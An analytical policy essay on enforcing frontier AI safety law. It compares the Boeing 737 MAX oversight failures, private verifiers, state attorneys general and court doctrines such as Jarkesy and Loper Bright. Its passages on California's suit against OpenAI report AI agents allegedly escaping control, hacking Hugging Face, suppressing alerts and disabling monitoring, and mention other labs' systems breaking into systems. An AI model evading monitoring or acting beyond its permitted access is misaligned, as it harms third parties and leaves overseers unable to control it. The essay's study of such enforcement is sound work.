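In December 2018, between the crashes, the FAA's own staff estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA had told pilots how to respond to a failure and expected Boeing to correct the software, so it let the aircraft keep flying. It grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, after China, the EU and many other authorities had done so.

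The public learned of that estimate a year later from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which published its final report in September 2020 after an 18-month investigation. The committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed pilots would react in four seconds. Several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test, and none told the agency. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

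In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, bars managers from interfering with them, and makes manufacturers disclose important safety information about systems such as MCAS. The Act still lets the FAA delegate work to these employees, but it has made some pressure on them easier to punish. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing for violations that included pressing one of these employees to approve a 737 MAX that he had found did not meet the standards.

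Later court cases revealed different facts. In January 2021, Boeing admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and the prosecutors agreed to drop the criminal charge after three years if Boeing complied with the agreement. They charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him. In a separate suit in Delaware, shareholders used their right to inspect company records to show that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before the crashes.

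| Institution | What it found | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | About 15 more fatal crashes likely without a fix | December 2019, through the House committee |
| House committee | The simulator result and the pressure on Boeing's certifying staff | 2020 |
| Federal prosecutors | Two pilots had deceived the FAA | January 2021, in the settlement |
| Delaware court | The board had no aircraft safety committee | 2021 |

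Of these bodies, the FAA knew the most while the second crash could still have been prevented. The House committee was the best at getting documents from both Boeing and the FAA, but it began after 346 people had died. The bodies also didn't share what they had. Boeing gave prosecutors a pilot's damaging messages about MCAS in February 2019, but the FAA didn't receive them until October.

The criminal case then showed that a judge can do little once prosecutors want to settle. Judge Reed O'Connor in Texas ruled in 2022 that the people killed were legally victims of Boeing's crime, but he found that he couldn't rewrite the settlement for their families. In January 2024, two days before the settlement was due to expire, a panel blew off a MAX in flight. Prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken it, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024, partly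 because it gave the court too small a role in choosing and supervising an independent monitor.

In May 2025, under a new administration, the Justice Department dropped the guilty plea in return for a $1.1 billion package of fines, compensation and safety spending. The package replaced the independent monitor with a consultant Boeing would hire. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He wrote that the agreement failed to secure the accountability needed for public safety, but that he had no legal power to keep the prosecution going. Families of the victims asked a federal appeals court to revive the case.

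An outside AI auditor would have more freedom than Boeing's certifying staff, because she wouldn't depend on the developer for her whole career. But under the Illinois act she would report to the developer and have no duty to warn the state, so a danger like the one found in Boeing's simulator could still be kept private until the redacted report was published.

### The case for private verification

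King considers flexibility the greatest advantage of private verification, because Congress wouldn't have to write today's technical standards into law and verifiers could update their tests as models change. He also expects the system to attract leading experts, including former AI company engineers, insurance specialists and people from AI safety institutes. The approach draws on a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them.

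Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, private verifiers also have the advantage that the President can't dismiss their leaders. This protects them only partly, because an official he controls would still grant and revoke their licenses.

King expects competition to keep verifiers good, since no developer wants one with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But developers have no similar reason to avoid a verifier that is too lenient. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, 2011) found a similar problem among rating agencies, which competed for fees from the companies they rated. As Fitch gained market share, its two larger rivals' ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well.

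The FRONTIER Act would also shield licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. A small firm might refuse to assess a model that could cause $1 billion in damage unless it had some protection. But this shield is so broad that a careless verifier would have little to fear from a court and would mainly risk losing its license. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry, which would give Congress a warning but wouldn't change who hires them.

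ARI's plan for government examiners would remove the client relationship, but it depends on the government hiring people it has so far struggled to attract. Congress could instead keep private verifiers and copy more of the Gujarat design. Developers would pay into a fund, the Commerce Department would assign each developer a verifier for a fixed term, and government testers would repeat a sample of the verifiers' work.

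Assigning verifiers would be harder with a handful of AI companies than with hundreds of factories. There may be only three or four qualified verifiers, some of which have already advised the developer in question. Developers would also object to opening their most valuable secrets to a firm they hadn't chosen. An official whom the President can dismiss might send the strictest verifier to a company the President dislikes. A public lottery among the qualified firms would prevent that.

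## State attorneys general as enforcers

Auditors, employees and company reports can reveal that a developer broke a safety duty, but someone has to take the developer to court. California, New York and Illinois give that job to the state attorney general. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and the governor appoints one in most of the others.

An attorney general can investigate long before she has enough evidence to sue. According to Mondaq, she can demand documents, issue subpoenas and compel testimony. Where no AI statute applies, she can rely on general laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. But she can't fine a company herself; she has to file a civil case, and a court decides whether the company broke the law and what it must pay. She also usually needs a judge to enforce a subpoena if a company resists it.

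Voters choose the attorney general, who brings the cases, and a judge decides them. If she sues an unpopular AI company on thin evidence to please voters, she should lose. But if she ignores a serious breach because the company is popular or donates to her party, no case reaches the court, and a judge will almost never order her to bring one. Only voters can punish her for ignoring the breach, and they must first learn that she did.

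### From a warning to a penalty in California

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A skipped test is not a critical safety incident, so the company that skipped its biological weapons test to meet a launch date has nothing to report. Members of the public can also report incidents (California Governor's office, 2025), but an outsider would rarely know that the test was skipped.

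The warning would more likely come from an employee, whom SB 53 protects from retaliation. According to the California Legislature analysis, legislators left a large gap in this protection by removing contractors before passing the bill. An outside biologist hired to run the test would therefore risk her contract if she reported that the company had canceled the test.

The attorney general, currently Rob Bonta, would then ask for the test records and the internal messages about the launch. If they confirmed the breach, he could sue. The penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026), covers failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own framework. A company that skipped the test and then published a report implying otherwise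 might have committed two violations, with a maximum penalty of $2 million.

By early December 2026 Bonta had not announced any lawsuit seeking SB 53's penalties, although a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking the act within weeks of its taking effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated, as a precaution, as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

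OpenAI answered that the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work autonomously over long periods, and that it had found no such ability in its tests of GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. Bonta's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

This would have been a hard case for a court because OpenAI had written the rule that bound it. In contract disputes, judges often read an unclear term against the party that drafted it, but nobody knows whether a California judge would do the same with a safety framework. If judges instead accept any reasonable reading the developer offers, companies will have a motive to write vague frameworks.

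ZwillGen explains that from January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of critical incidents, and the attorney general must produce a separate annual report. Voters will then have some idea of how many warnings the state receives and can compare that with the number of lawsuits. But the incident data will be anonymous, so voters won't know which companies the warnings concerned.

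### How large a fine has to be

A company that weighs only money will break a rule if the expected gain is larger than the expected fine. Let F be the fine and q the probability that the state discovers the breach and wins its case. (In the voting model, q was the chance that voters learn whether a decision was right.) The fine deters the company only if

qF > the gain from the breach.

In May 2026 Anthropic stated that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year. A company of that size takes in $1 million, SB 53's maximum fine for one violation, about every 11 minutes. Suppose it skips a test to launch a model a week early, and the early launch adds 1% to that week's revenue. It gains about $9 million, so the fine would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. Better audits and more whistleblowers can raise q, the chance of being caught, but they can't raise the expected fine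 for one violation above $1 million.

The table uses the same company and assumes a one-in-three chance that the state discovers and punishes the breach.

| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine | Time needed to earn the expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $0.33 million | 4 minutes |
| RAISE Act, one repeat violation | $3 million | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), 90-day violation | $90 million | $30 million | 5.6 hours |
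| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.41 billion | $470 million | 3.7 days |

The condition includes only the fine. A lawsuit also takes up executives' time, puts internal messages on the public record and may worry customers such as banks and hospitals. These effects could matter far more than $1 million to a company that sells itself as careful, but the company can discount them if the attorney general seldom sues.

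### California's suit over escaped agents

Bonta's largest case against an AI developer rests on older laws. On November 16, 2026, he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in which its agents acted without permission. He claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. He also claims that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a whole community.

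SB 53 was a poor fit for the attack itself. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that the act's reportable incidents mostly involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe, and the attack injured nobody. The act might cover some of OpenAI's other incidents, because its definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, as the National Law Review explains. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Only OpenAI's records could show whether the agents used deception.

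OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the company had made only 27 such incidents public when Bonta sued. The incidents were not necessarily successful cyberattacks, and no court has yet tested the allegations. If the complaint's figure is right, the public knew about only a third of the incidents, and the state learned of the rest from the company.

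*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that California attorney general Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, redacted messages and "a smattering of publicly available information". OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed his office several times. It also objects that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found.

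The European Commission ran into a similar difficulty when it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. Once a lawsuit begins, though, each side can demand evidence from the other through discovery, which a judge supervises. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, quotes Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, who thinks discovery might produce a fuller account of what happened. He also notes that a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better. A settlement before trial could leave much of the evidence private.

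The power to obtain such an order is an important advantage over SB 53, which provides only for fines in a case like this. The penalties are harder to predict. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each and penalized two OpenAI companies for all of them, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for one violation. But judges can count each misleading statement as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each misleading communication about its pelvic mesh implants. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from the alleged misconduct.

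The nuisance claim is riskier. Local governments in California used the same theory against makers of lead paint and obtained a $305 million settlement in 2019, after 19 years. Oklahoma's highest court rejected the theory in 2021 in a case about opioid painkillers. In both disputes people had already been hurt, whereas much of Bonta's argument concerns possible future harm, such as an attack on a hospital or power grid.

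Other states may follow. Myrow reports that fifteen have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack. Pennsylvania's Republican attorney general, Dave Sunday, joined the coalition, which argues that OpenAI failed to test its model responsibly (Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) says that a few states have filed or are considering actions over intrusions by AI agents, generally under consumer protection law.

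### New York's regulator and its attorney general

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the state can't yet punish anyone under it. Unlike California, New York will have a specialist office to support the attorney general. According to Alston & Bird, the office will sit inside the Department of Financial Services, write rules on safety, transparency and incident reporting, charge developers fees and publish an annual report. It will oversee large AI developers in general, not only those that serve banks.

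If a developer skipped a promised safety test in New York in February 2027, it would break its duty to follow its published plan. The specialist office might notice the missing result, but Attorney General Letitia James would have to bring the case before a state judge.

James can also find breaches herself. In September 2026, she asked workers at AI companies to report dangerous or illegal conduct through a confidential online portal, according to Mondaq. Voters elect her, while the governor appoints the head of the Department of Financial Services, so an employee who thinks one office is ignoring a problem can go to the other.

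On November 17 James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. It will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act, give technical help to other investigations and propose new policies. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that the unit is part of her Economic Justice Division, alongside the existing internet and technology bureau. James was still recruiting lawyers for the unit in late November, about five weeks before the act was due to take effect.

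New York's attorney general doesn't have to wait for the RAISE Act before suing over an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers. She has said she will use the civil remedies in the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. New York's FAIR Business Act also lets her sue over unfair or abusive conduct even if it isn't aimed at consumers, as Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026) explains. The act makes her responsible for protecting businesses too, which could matter for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, a New York company.

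### Votes, donations and technical staff

An elected attorney general has reason to act early on a subject that worries voters, even before the legal standards are settled. California held its attorney general election on November 3, 2026. Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI about a month before the election and filed his suit 13 days after it. The timing doesn't prove a political motive, since the attack happened in July and investigations take time.

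OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is harder to resolve. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also said their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. OpenAI's incident was far larger, and an attorney general with limited staff may reasonably begin with the worst case. But the judge will decide only whether OpenAI broke the law, so Bonta doesn't have to prove that his choice of defendant was fair.

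Bonta sued OpenAI even though California also had financial reasons to leave the company alone. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the investment helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. An agency head whom the governor could dismiss might have found it harder to sue, because the governor has to balance the budget.

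Campaign money can discourage an attorney general from enforcing the law. In 2014, Eric Lipton of The New York Times reported that corporate lawyers and lobbyists courted attorneys general at party fundraising events. Missouri's attorney general, Chris Koster, withdrew his office from an investigation of the drink 5-Hour Energy after a lawyer for its maker approached him at one of these events. Nobody proved that donations had changed his mind, but most consumers had no such access to him. AI companies and their investors can afford the same access. In 2025, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started with more than $100 million for state and federal politics.

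Attorneys general also make deals without a judge's ruling. Bonta supervises California's charities, and in October 2025 he agreed not to oppose OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company in return for promises about safety and the nonprofit's control of the company. The following May, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups asked him to revisit the deal because they believed it did too little to protect the nonprofit's mission and money (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026).

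A shortage of technical staff may limit an attorney general's office more than politics does. In late 2025 Bonta was still planning to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). An attorney general can hire outside experts for a single case. Bonta needed little expertise to argue that agents shouldn't break into other people's computers. But a dispute over whether a biological test was rigorous enough would require much more, and an office that can't judge the test might sue only over missing documents and obvious accidents.

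### Many states, one company

Having many attorneys general protects against one who is timid or captured. If 15 of them each independently had a 10% chance of suing over the same incident, the chance that at least one would sue would be 79%. In practice they share information and watch one another, so the true figure could be higher or lower. SB 53 lacks this protection because only California's attorney general can enforce it.

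States also differ in the penalties they can seek. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over alleged dangers from ChatGPT and sought up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). That is four times the figure in Bonta's case. A developer can't easily train a different model for each state, so the strictest settlement may in practice become a national rule.

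Coalitions of attorneys general have produced national rules before. In 1998, 46 states settled with the largest tobacco companies, which agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, restrict their advertising and release internal documents. The settlement achieved more than Congress had at the time, but it came after decades of deaths from smoking. Coalitions can also lose members after elections, and 13 new attorneys general will take office in January 2027.

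### Federal attempts to override state law

A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, a rule called preemption. Congress has considered preempting state AI laws several times. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year limit on such laws from a budget bill. When supporters tried again that autumn, 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in opposition.

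President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, told the Commerce Department to identify laws to target within 90 days, and told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard, according to AI Agent Store's *Ethics & Safety Weekly AI News* (2026). The order can't cancel a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act little more than a week after the order (PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026)).

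Critics of preemption often underrate the democratic case for it. If a San Francisco judge orders OpenAI to change how it trains its models, the change will affect users in Texas and Ohio, who can't vote against California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Developers may also face conflicting demands from several states. But Congress has not passed a safety duty to replace the state ones. If it removed them now, voters in every state would lose an enforcer, and no federal official would have an equivalent law to enforce.

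Attorneys general have an interest in this dispute because preemption would reduce their power. But many also want federal rules. In September 2026, Bonta and a bipartisan coalition urged Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers immediately, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's office, 2026).

Bonta's current suit might survive the FRONTIER Act's ban on new state safety duties because he relies partly on an old law against misleading the public. OpenAI could argue that a court order to test its models differently is a new state safety duty. Judges would have to decide how far the ban reaches.

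### California's November 2026 recommendations

On November 18, two days after Bonta sued, Newsom released recommendations for a stronger state system. The Government Operations Agency prepared them with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who had proposed licensed private regulators.

The plan would give most of the new power to state agencies under the governor. They would set minimum safety standards, so developers could no longer choose their own. They would also license the private organizations that test models against those standards. The state could also cap the use of AI to develop more capable AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). In an emergency, officials could order a dangerous model shut down, and the developer could challenge the order in court.

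Several proposals would make breaches easier to find. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, and whistleblower protections would cover contractors and former employees (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Verifiers would give regulators unredacted findings (UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The experts also asked the state to consider assigning verifiers to developers, which would remove part of the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment exposed. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

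Bonta's successors would have better evidence and a state standard to cite in court, but they would no longer be the main public enforcers. The governor's appointees would usually see the evidence first and could act in an emergency without waiting for a lawsuit. A governor could also restrain them more easily than a separately elected attorney general. CalMatters does not list higher fines among the proposals. If legislators kept SB 53's $1 million maximum, the state would catch more breaches, but companies might still profit from them.

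None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, was California's attorney general from 2017 to 2021.

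## Courts with tenured judges

Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI will succeed only if he persuades a judge in San Francisco. Judges also decide whether a regulator's fine is lawful and what a safety law means. To decide fairly, they need protection from anyone who might punish them for their rulings.

### What protects a judge

US federal judges hold office for life unless they misbehave, and Congress can't cut their pay. Lawyers call them Article III judges, after the article of the Constitution that protects them. A president who dislikes a ruling can't dismiss the judge who made it. Congress can remove a judge only by impeachment, which requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate to convict. The Senate has convicted just eight judges since 1789.

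Life tenure also gives judges some protection from industry influence, since a judge who never needs another job has little reason to please a future employer. But judges can still own shares. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that 131 federal judges had unlawfully heard cases involving companies in which they or their families held stock. Congress responded with a law requiring judges' stock trades to be posted online.

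Judges at the EU Court of Justice serve six-year terms, which governments can renew. Only their colleagues on the court can remove them early, but a judge who wants a second term needs her own government to nominate her again. The court reduces the pressure on judges to please their governments by issuing a single judgment with no dissents and no record of votes, so a government can't tell how its judge voted.

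Elected state judges have less job security than tenured judges, and how much they have depends on the length of their terms. New York's main trial judges serve for 14 years. California's governor appoints most trial judges, but they must then stand in nonpartisan elections for six-year terms. When a private opponent from another state sues a company, the company can often move the case to a federal judge. An AI developer sued by a state usually can't, because the rule applies to disputes between citizens of different states and a state is not a citizen. An elected judge will probably hear a state's suit unless it depends on federal law.

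Federal judges are accountable in other ways. They must give reasons, usually in public, and a higher court can correct them. Voters influence who becomes a judge by electing the President, who nominates judges, and the senators, who confirm them. Elected lawmakers can also change a law after a judge has interpreted it. If a California court let a company skip a test because its safety framework was vague, the state legislature could require clearer frameworks. Constitutional rulings such as *Slaughter* are much harder to change, because ordinary legislation can't override them.

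### When a US agency may fine a company

Unlike the European Commission, an American agency often has to go to court before it can fine a company. This is because the Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees a jury in "Suits at common law", the kinds of case that English courts traditionally decided with juries.

The Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy* (2024) concerned George Jarkesy, an investment adviser whom the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, accused of fraud. The SEC could have sued him in federal court, before a jury and a judge with life tenure. Instead it took the case to a judge on its own staff, who could consider hearsay that a federal court would have excluded. On appeal, a court would have to accept the SEC's factual findings if the record adequately supported them. The SEC fined Jarkesy and his firm $300,000.

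The justices held 6–3 that Jarkesy had a right to a jury. Chief Justice Roberts gave most weight to the purpose of the penalty, because courts of law traditionally handled fines meant to punish rather than to restore what someone had lost. He added that securities fraud closely resembles ordinary fraud. Congress can still let agencies decide cases about "public rights", such as taxes, immigration and public benefits, without a jury, but the majority found that Jarkesy's case was not one of these.

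Under this test, an AI developer's right to a jury could depend on which duty it broke. A false statement about a safety test looks like fraud, and failing to reduce a known risk looks like negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. But nothing in the 18th century resembled a duty to report an AI incident within 72 hours. In 1977 the Supreme Court let an agency fine employers for unsafe workplaces because the duties were new, and *Jarkesy* did not overrule that decision. Matthew Wiener, in The Regulatory Review's *A Small Win for Agency Adjudication* (2026), thinks judges could reasonably disagree about which modern claims count as traditional.

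The justices are now considering the public rights exception in *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards*, which they heard on November 10, 2026. The Labor Department ordered a New Jersey farm to pay $556,745 in back wages and penalties over its treatment of foreign workers, according to Townhall's *The Prosecutor Shouldn’t Also Wear the Robe* (2026). The government's lawyer warned that sending every penalty to federal court would be "catastrophic", because agencies with limited resources would leave many violations unpunished (KJZZ, *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine for law violations*, 2026). A ruling is likely by the end of June 2027. Until then, Congress can't be sure which AI safety fines it could leave to an agency.

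### Orders that a company can ignore

In *FCC v. AT&T*, decided 8–1 on June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court accepted a system in which an agency has a role but does not make the final decision. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, had fined AT&T $57 million and Verizon nearly $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. Both companies paid, then argued unsuccessfully that *Jarkesy* gave them a right to a jury.

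According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the FCC won because its orders aren't binding. The SEC could collect its fines by garnishing wages, but the FCC depends on the Justice Department, which has to sue a company that refuses to pay and win a trial de novo, in which the court decides both the facts and the law afresh. The company can insist on a jury. Roberts wrote that, in this trial, "it is as if the Commission never found any facts at all" (Faegre Drinker (2026)).

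Justice Clarence Thomas dissented because he thought the ruling came too late to be fair to companies that had already paid. He noted that when AT&T and Verizon paid, no carrier had ever received a jury trial in such a collection case (Gorge News Center's *SCOTUS Delivers 8-1 Blow to AT&T, Verizon in $100M FCC Case* (2026)). That same month, T-Mobile, which had paid $92 million for itself and Sprint, asked for a chance to seek a refund.

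### Where the Justice Department can stop a penalty

Suppose Congress created an AI safety agency, and the agency decided that the company that skipped its biological weapons test should pay $50 million. The table shows what would happen next under four designs.

| Design | Who decides first | When the company has to pay | Who can drop the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC before *Jarkesy* | The agency's own judge | After the agency's final order | Agency heads |
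| FCC | The agency, usually on written arguments | After the government wins a new trial | Agency heads, then the Justice Department |
| Direct lawsuit, as in the FRONTIER Act | A court | After the court's judgment | The Justice Department, unless a state sues too |
| EU | The European Commission | After the Commission's decision, even if the company appeals | Commissioners |

With the SEC's old powers, the AI agency could charge the company, decide the case and collect the $50 million without help from the Justice Department. But the company could now demand a jury if a court thought its failure to test resembled negligence or fraud.

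Under the FCC design, the agency would send a notice, read the company's reply and order payment. The company could then ignore the order without owing interest, and the agency couldn't hold the unpaid order against it in other proceedings. The company wouldn't have to pay unless the Justice Department sued within five years.

This makes the fine a much weaker deterrent. If the Justice Department sued in 40% of the cases it received and won three-quarters of those, a $50 million order would have an expected cost of $15 million. If it sued every time, the figure would be $37.5 million. Delay also lowers the cost. At an 8% annual return, the company would need to set aside only $34 million today to pay $50 million in five years.

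The FCC's attempts to punish illegal automated phone calls show how hard it can be for an agency to collect fines when it relies on another department to enforce them. The FCC issued more than $600 million in fines in one year, but told lawmakers that collecting them was cumbersome because it had to hand unpaid fines to the Justice Department. According to an FCC report cited by Commsrisk, the department collected none of these fines in 2022 or in the first 11 months of 2023. The FCC shared the blame, as it had referred only three penalty orders over unwanted calls since 2020, according to testimony quoted in Techdirt's *FCC Robocall Enforcement A Feckless Mess, Experts Once Again Tell Congress*. Illegal callers are also harder to find and collect from than a large AI company would be.

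Politics can stop a case, as can a shortage of lawyers. A president who wanted to protect an AI developer could have the Justice Department not bring a case against it. The department could cite limited resources or more urgent work without saying the company was innocent, and a judge would have no case to decide.

Still, the FCC design has one advantage over a direct lawsuit, because the agency's order can put its findings on the public record before the Justice Department decides whether to sue. If the department then does nothing, voters and members of Congress can see that it dropped a $50 million case. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Justice Department could decide not to sue before anyone outside the government had heard of the breach. The bill's main safeguard is that state attorneys general could opt in and sue too.

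Congress could also let an agency go to court itself. Senator Ben Ray Luján has proposed letting the FCC do this to collect robocall fines if the Justice Department hasn't taken up a case within 120 days (Broadband Breakfast's *Luján Bill Would Let FCC Collect Robocall Fines*). A similar rule for AI would prevent cases from being dropped through neglect. It would be less effective against a president determined to block them, who since *Slaughter* can dismiss the agency's leaders.

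Companies sometimes pay fines even when they don't have to. Telecom lawyers expect the Justice Department to support the FCC over large fines, and they say defying a regulator that controls so much of a company's business is hard (Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon, T-Mobile Want Refunds on Location Data Fines* (2026)). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026) adds that long investigations often push companies to settle. An AI regulator would have less of this leverage unless it also controlled something developers needed, such as permission to release a model.

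### Who decides what "catastrophic risk" means

Laws on frontier AI contain many ambiguous terms. For 40 years, when a federal statute was ambiguous, judges had to accept the responsible agency's interpretation if it was reasonable, a rule called Chevron deference after a 1984 case about air pollution. The Supreme Court overturned it in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), one of several rulings over two decades that reduced regulators' legal authority, according to TV Tech's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC’s Authority to Levy Fines*.

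*Loper Bright* arose because a fisheries agency made herring companies pay for the observers it required on their boats, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. The statute did not clearly give the agency that power. An AI law that required outside testing but did not specify who pays for it could lead to the same dispute.

The phrase "catastrophic risk" would be harder to interpret. California's definition covers only "foreseeable and material" risks. Suppose Congress copied these words, and an agency decided that a risk was material if its chance of occurring was above one in 10,000 a year. A developer whose model carried a risk of one in 5,000 might argue that only a chance above one in 1,000 was material. Before 2024, a judge who found the agency's reading reasonable had to uphold it, even if she preferred the developer's. Now she has to choose the best reading herself, though she may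 find the agency's expertise persuasive.

Few judges know much about AI risk, but in an ordinary appeal they still treat with respect an agency's factual findings, such as the estimate of one in 5,000. *Loper Bright* concerns the meaning of "material", and engineering expertise can't determine how much risk that word allows.

The ruling also limits the President's influence. Now that he can dismiss almost any agency's leaders, deferring to an agency would often mean deferring to him. One administration could define "material" as one in 10,000 and the next could change it to one in 100, without a vote in Congress. A court's interpretation normally survives an election, but it also survives changes in the technology, and a bad early ruling could bind an agency for years.

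Congress can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing the number into the statute or expressly telling an agency to define the term. *Loper Bright* allows such delegation, and judges then check mainly whether the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned sensibly. The FRONTIER Act delegates some of these decisions by directing the Under Secretary for AI Security to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. *Loper Bright* doesn't bind state courts, which have their own rules about when to defer to agencies.

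### How the EU court reviews a fine

EU judges have more control over the size of a regulator's fine than American appeals courts usually do. A company appeals first to the General Court, which is part of the EU Court of Justice. Its judges can cancel the fine, or raise or lower it themselves instead of sending the case back. They rarely raise fines, but in 2007 the court increased a fine of about €35 million on the chemical company BASF by €54,000.

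Doing nothing helps a company under the FCC's design but hurts it under the EU's. If the European Commission fined a developer €300 million, the fine would stand unless the developer appealed in time and persuaded the judges that something was wrong with it. An appeal doesn't suspend the fine, so the developer would normally have to pay or provide a bank guarantee during the appeal.

The court interprets the law for itself and checks that the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, but it has traditionally given the Commission more freedom over complex technical assessments. If the Commission fined a developer because it found the developer's biological tests too weak, the judges might therefore question the size of the fine more readily than the Commission's scientific judgment.

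Strong review can take a very long time. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for unfairly excluding a competitor. The General Court upheld the fine in 2014, the higher court sent the case back in 2017, and the General Court canceled the fine in 2022. The Commission appealed and lost in 2024. By then it had imposed a new fine of €376 million for the part of Intel's conduct that the judges hadn't cleared, and in December 2025 the General Court cut this to about €237 million. The judges had shown independence from the Commission, but the review took 16 years, several times longer than an AI model stays in use.

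### Sweden's courts as regulators

Courts usually get involved after a company or an agency has acted, but Sweden's five land and environment courts have a much earlier role. They decide whether the country's most hazardous plants, such as refineries and large chemical works, may operate, and they set conditions on pollution and safety. In a major case, a legally trained judge sits with a technical judge, usually an engineer or scientist, and two expert members, normally one who knows environmental protection and one who knows industry. The technical judge has the same security of tenure as the legally trained judge.

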